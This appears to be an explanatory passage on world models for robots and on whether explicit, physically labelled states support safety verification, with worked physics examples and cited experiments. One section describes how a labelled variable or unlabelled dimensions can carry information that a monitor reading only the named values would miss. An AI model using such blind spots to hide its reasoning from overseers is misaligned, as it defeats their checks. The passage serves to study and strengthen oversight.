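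Even here, a parameter can absorb effects other than the one it is named for. Suppose a cup slides down a table that slopes by one degree, and the engineer assumes the table is level. If the true friction coefficient is 0.30, the best fit is about 0.28, because the slope partly offsets friction. The simulator then predicts downhill slides correctly but overestimates how far a cup pushed uphill will slide by about 12%. The cup's mass can't be determined from the slides either, because it cancels out of the calculation, so its fitted value may be arbitrary.

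Other models, such as WorldCloner and VisualPredicator, both surveyed in *Four Principles*, use symbolic rules. WorldCloner learns these rules and uses them to adapt when its environment changes. A person can read a rule such as "if the gripper closes on the cup, the cup moves with the gripper" and notice that it doesn't account for an oily handle. However, a neural network may still determine whether the rule applies. VisualPredicator, for example, uses vision-language models to check whether its symbolic conditions hold. If the network misclassifies an empty gripper as full, the prediction will be wrong even if the rule is correct.

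### Four principles and their first tests

*Four Principles* argues that designers should build in physical meaning from the start:

- Divide the state by purpose. A driving model could have one part for the car's own motion, one for interactions with other road users, and one for everything else.
- Make the state change as the scene does. If $f$ changes an image and $g$ is the corresponding change to the state, training should make $\mathrm{enc}(f(x)) = g(\mathrm{enc}(x))$. Shifting the picture of a cart to the right should shift its position variable by the matching amount.
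- Use whatever labels exist, including ranges and general physical knowledge. One suggested penalty, $\sum_t \|p_t - 2p_{t+1} + p_{t+2}\|^2$, is zero when position $p$ changes at a constant rate.
- Divide the decoder. Small networks can each draw one part of the image, which should make them easier to verify than one large network.

The third suggestion shows how a physical assumption can backfire. A ball that hits a wall at position 0 and bounces back may pass through positions 1, 0 and 1. The penalty for this correct path is $(1 - 0 + 1)^2 = 4$, so it encourages the model to smooth out the bounce.

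The paper tested the principles on two simple simulations, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. Dividing the encoder reduced the error in predicted physical states over longer horizons, and matched transformations and weak physical labels reduced it at every horizon. The divided decoder came at a cost:

| Simulation | Decoder | Parameters | Mean squared image error |
|---|---|---|---|
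| Cart and pole | Single | 200,259 | 0.029 |
| Cart and pole | Three parts | 144,665 | 0.052 |
| Lunar lander | Single | 360,773 | 0.188 |
| Lunar lander | Three parts | 78,101 | 0.306 |

The paper describes the quality as comparable, but the error rose by 81% on the first task and 63% on the second. The three-part decoders were also much smaller and received different inputs, so the division may not have caused the increase. The experiment didn't try to verify either decoder, so the expected gain remains untested.

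### Why a safety proof needs a readable model

The strongest demand for explicit models comes from people who want to prove that AI systems are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes combining three components: a world model that describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. If the world model is wrong, the system can be dangerous even when the proof is valid, so someone has to be able to check the model.

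An unreadable state makes verification difficult even when the mathematics works. Engineers can already verify some camera-based controllers by using a generative network to turn each possible state into an image and checking how the controller responds. But as *Four Principles* notes, if the states are unlabelled latent vectors, this verification gives no guarantee about the physical world. For example, proving that a latent vector stays inside some region doesn't establish that a knife stays away from a hand.

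Critics can object that nobody knows how to write an adequate model of a kitchen, let alone a city, and that a program detailed enough to be accurate might be too long for anyone to check. Reviewers can also approve every line and still miss something the model leaves out, such as a child who runs into the room.

One reply is to begin with narrow settings and use ranges instead of exact values. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second and the friction coefficient of its wheels is between 0.2 and 0.5. Its stopping distance, $v^2 / 2\mu g$, is between about 0.4 and 1 metre, so a safe controller must leave at least a metre. An inspector can see the assumed range and ask about oil on the floor. If oil reduced the coefficient to 0.05, the robot would need about 4 metres to stop, and a safety proof based on the original range wouldn't apply.

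Wider ranges cover more surprises but make the robot more cautious. Kim and colleagues' robot, for example, would not tip many bottles that were empty. Another safeguard is to compare predictions with observations while the robot runs, as Cao and Bansal's filter does, and switch to a simpler controller when the two differ. Both safeguards still require someone to guess which surprises matter, but others can at least challenge an assumption that is written down.

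### What a name can hide

A coordinate trained to match velocity can also carry other information. Suppose a model stores 2.00 for an empty cup moving at 2 units per second and 2.01 for a full cup moving at the same speed. The squared error for the full cup is only 0.0001, which may persist through training if the distinction improves later predictions. An inspector would read "velocity 2" in both cases, while the transition used the last digit to predict a spill. If replacing the coordinate with the true velocity made the model stop distinguishing the cups, that would expose the extra information.

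An explicit state is harder to oversee when some of its numbers have no labels. In the baseline model in *Four Principles*, the state had 64 numbers, but only the first few had physical labels (the cart and pole has four physical variables, and the lander has eight). The others could hold anything that helped prediction, so someone who monitored only the labelled numbers could miss the reason for a forecast.

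Some things can't be described with the available variables. The position and size of a towel don't show whether it is folded, and a box around a puddle doesn't show which way the water will run. Daniel and colleagues report a different problem, which is that models with a fixed set of object slots struggle when a scene contains many objects, because memory limits the number of slots.

A partly readable state can still help. If a state lists the positions and sizes of solid objects, a monitor can flag a prediction in which two of them overlap or one jumps across the room. This check requires no labelled examples of failure and works even when the transition is a transformer that nobody understands. It fails if the objects in the state don't match the ones in the room.

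### The case for leaving the state unstructured

So far, the structured models handle a much narrower range of video than large video generators and V-JEPA 2, though these still make mistakes. Daniel and colleagues acknowledge that their model needs small camera movements and recurring kinds of scene, and doesn't yet work on general video. LDR has been shown only on simple simulated objects, and Li and colleagues say it may not capture changes in appearance, such as in colour, which could include a hotplate starting to glow.

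*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) suggests, as a compromise, putting physical constraints on the variables that matter for action and leaving appearance to more flexible components. But designers would have to decide in advance which variables matter for action. They could treat a hotplate's glow as only appearance, for example, even though it matters when a robot reaches for the hotplate.

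When people know in advance what they need to ask, a tool added after training may be enough. Kim and colleagues' probe for overheated wax worked well on infrared images even though the model had no coordinate named "temperature", and designing the whole model around temperature would have added little for that purpose. An explicit state is more useful when a question comes up after deployment, because people can read a variable that nobody had thought to probe.

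It is an open question whether people would make good use of an explicit state. The tests by Daniel and colleagues measured video quality and robot control, those by Li and colleagues measured the motion of balls, and *Four Principles* measured errors in predicted states and images. None measured whether a person or an automatic monitor caught more bad predictions. An experiment could give two groups the same predictions, some of them wrong, and show only one group the named variables alongside the video. Some of the errors should involve things the state has no variable for, because readable numbers might make people less likely to look for what is missing.
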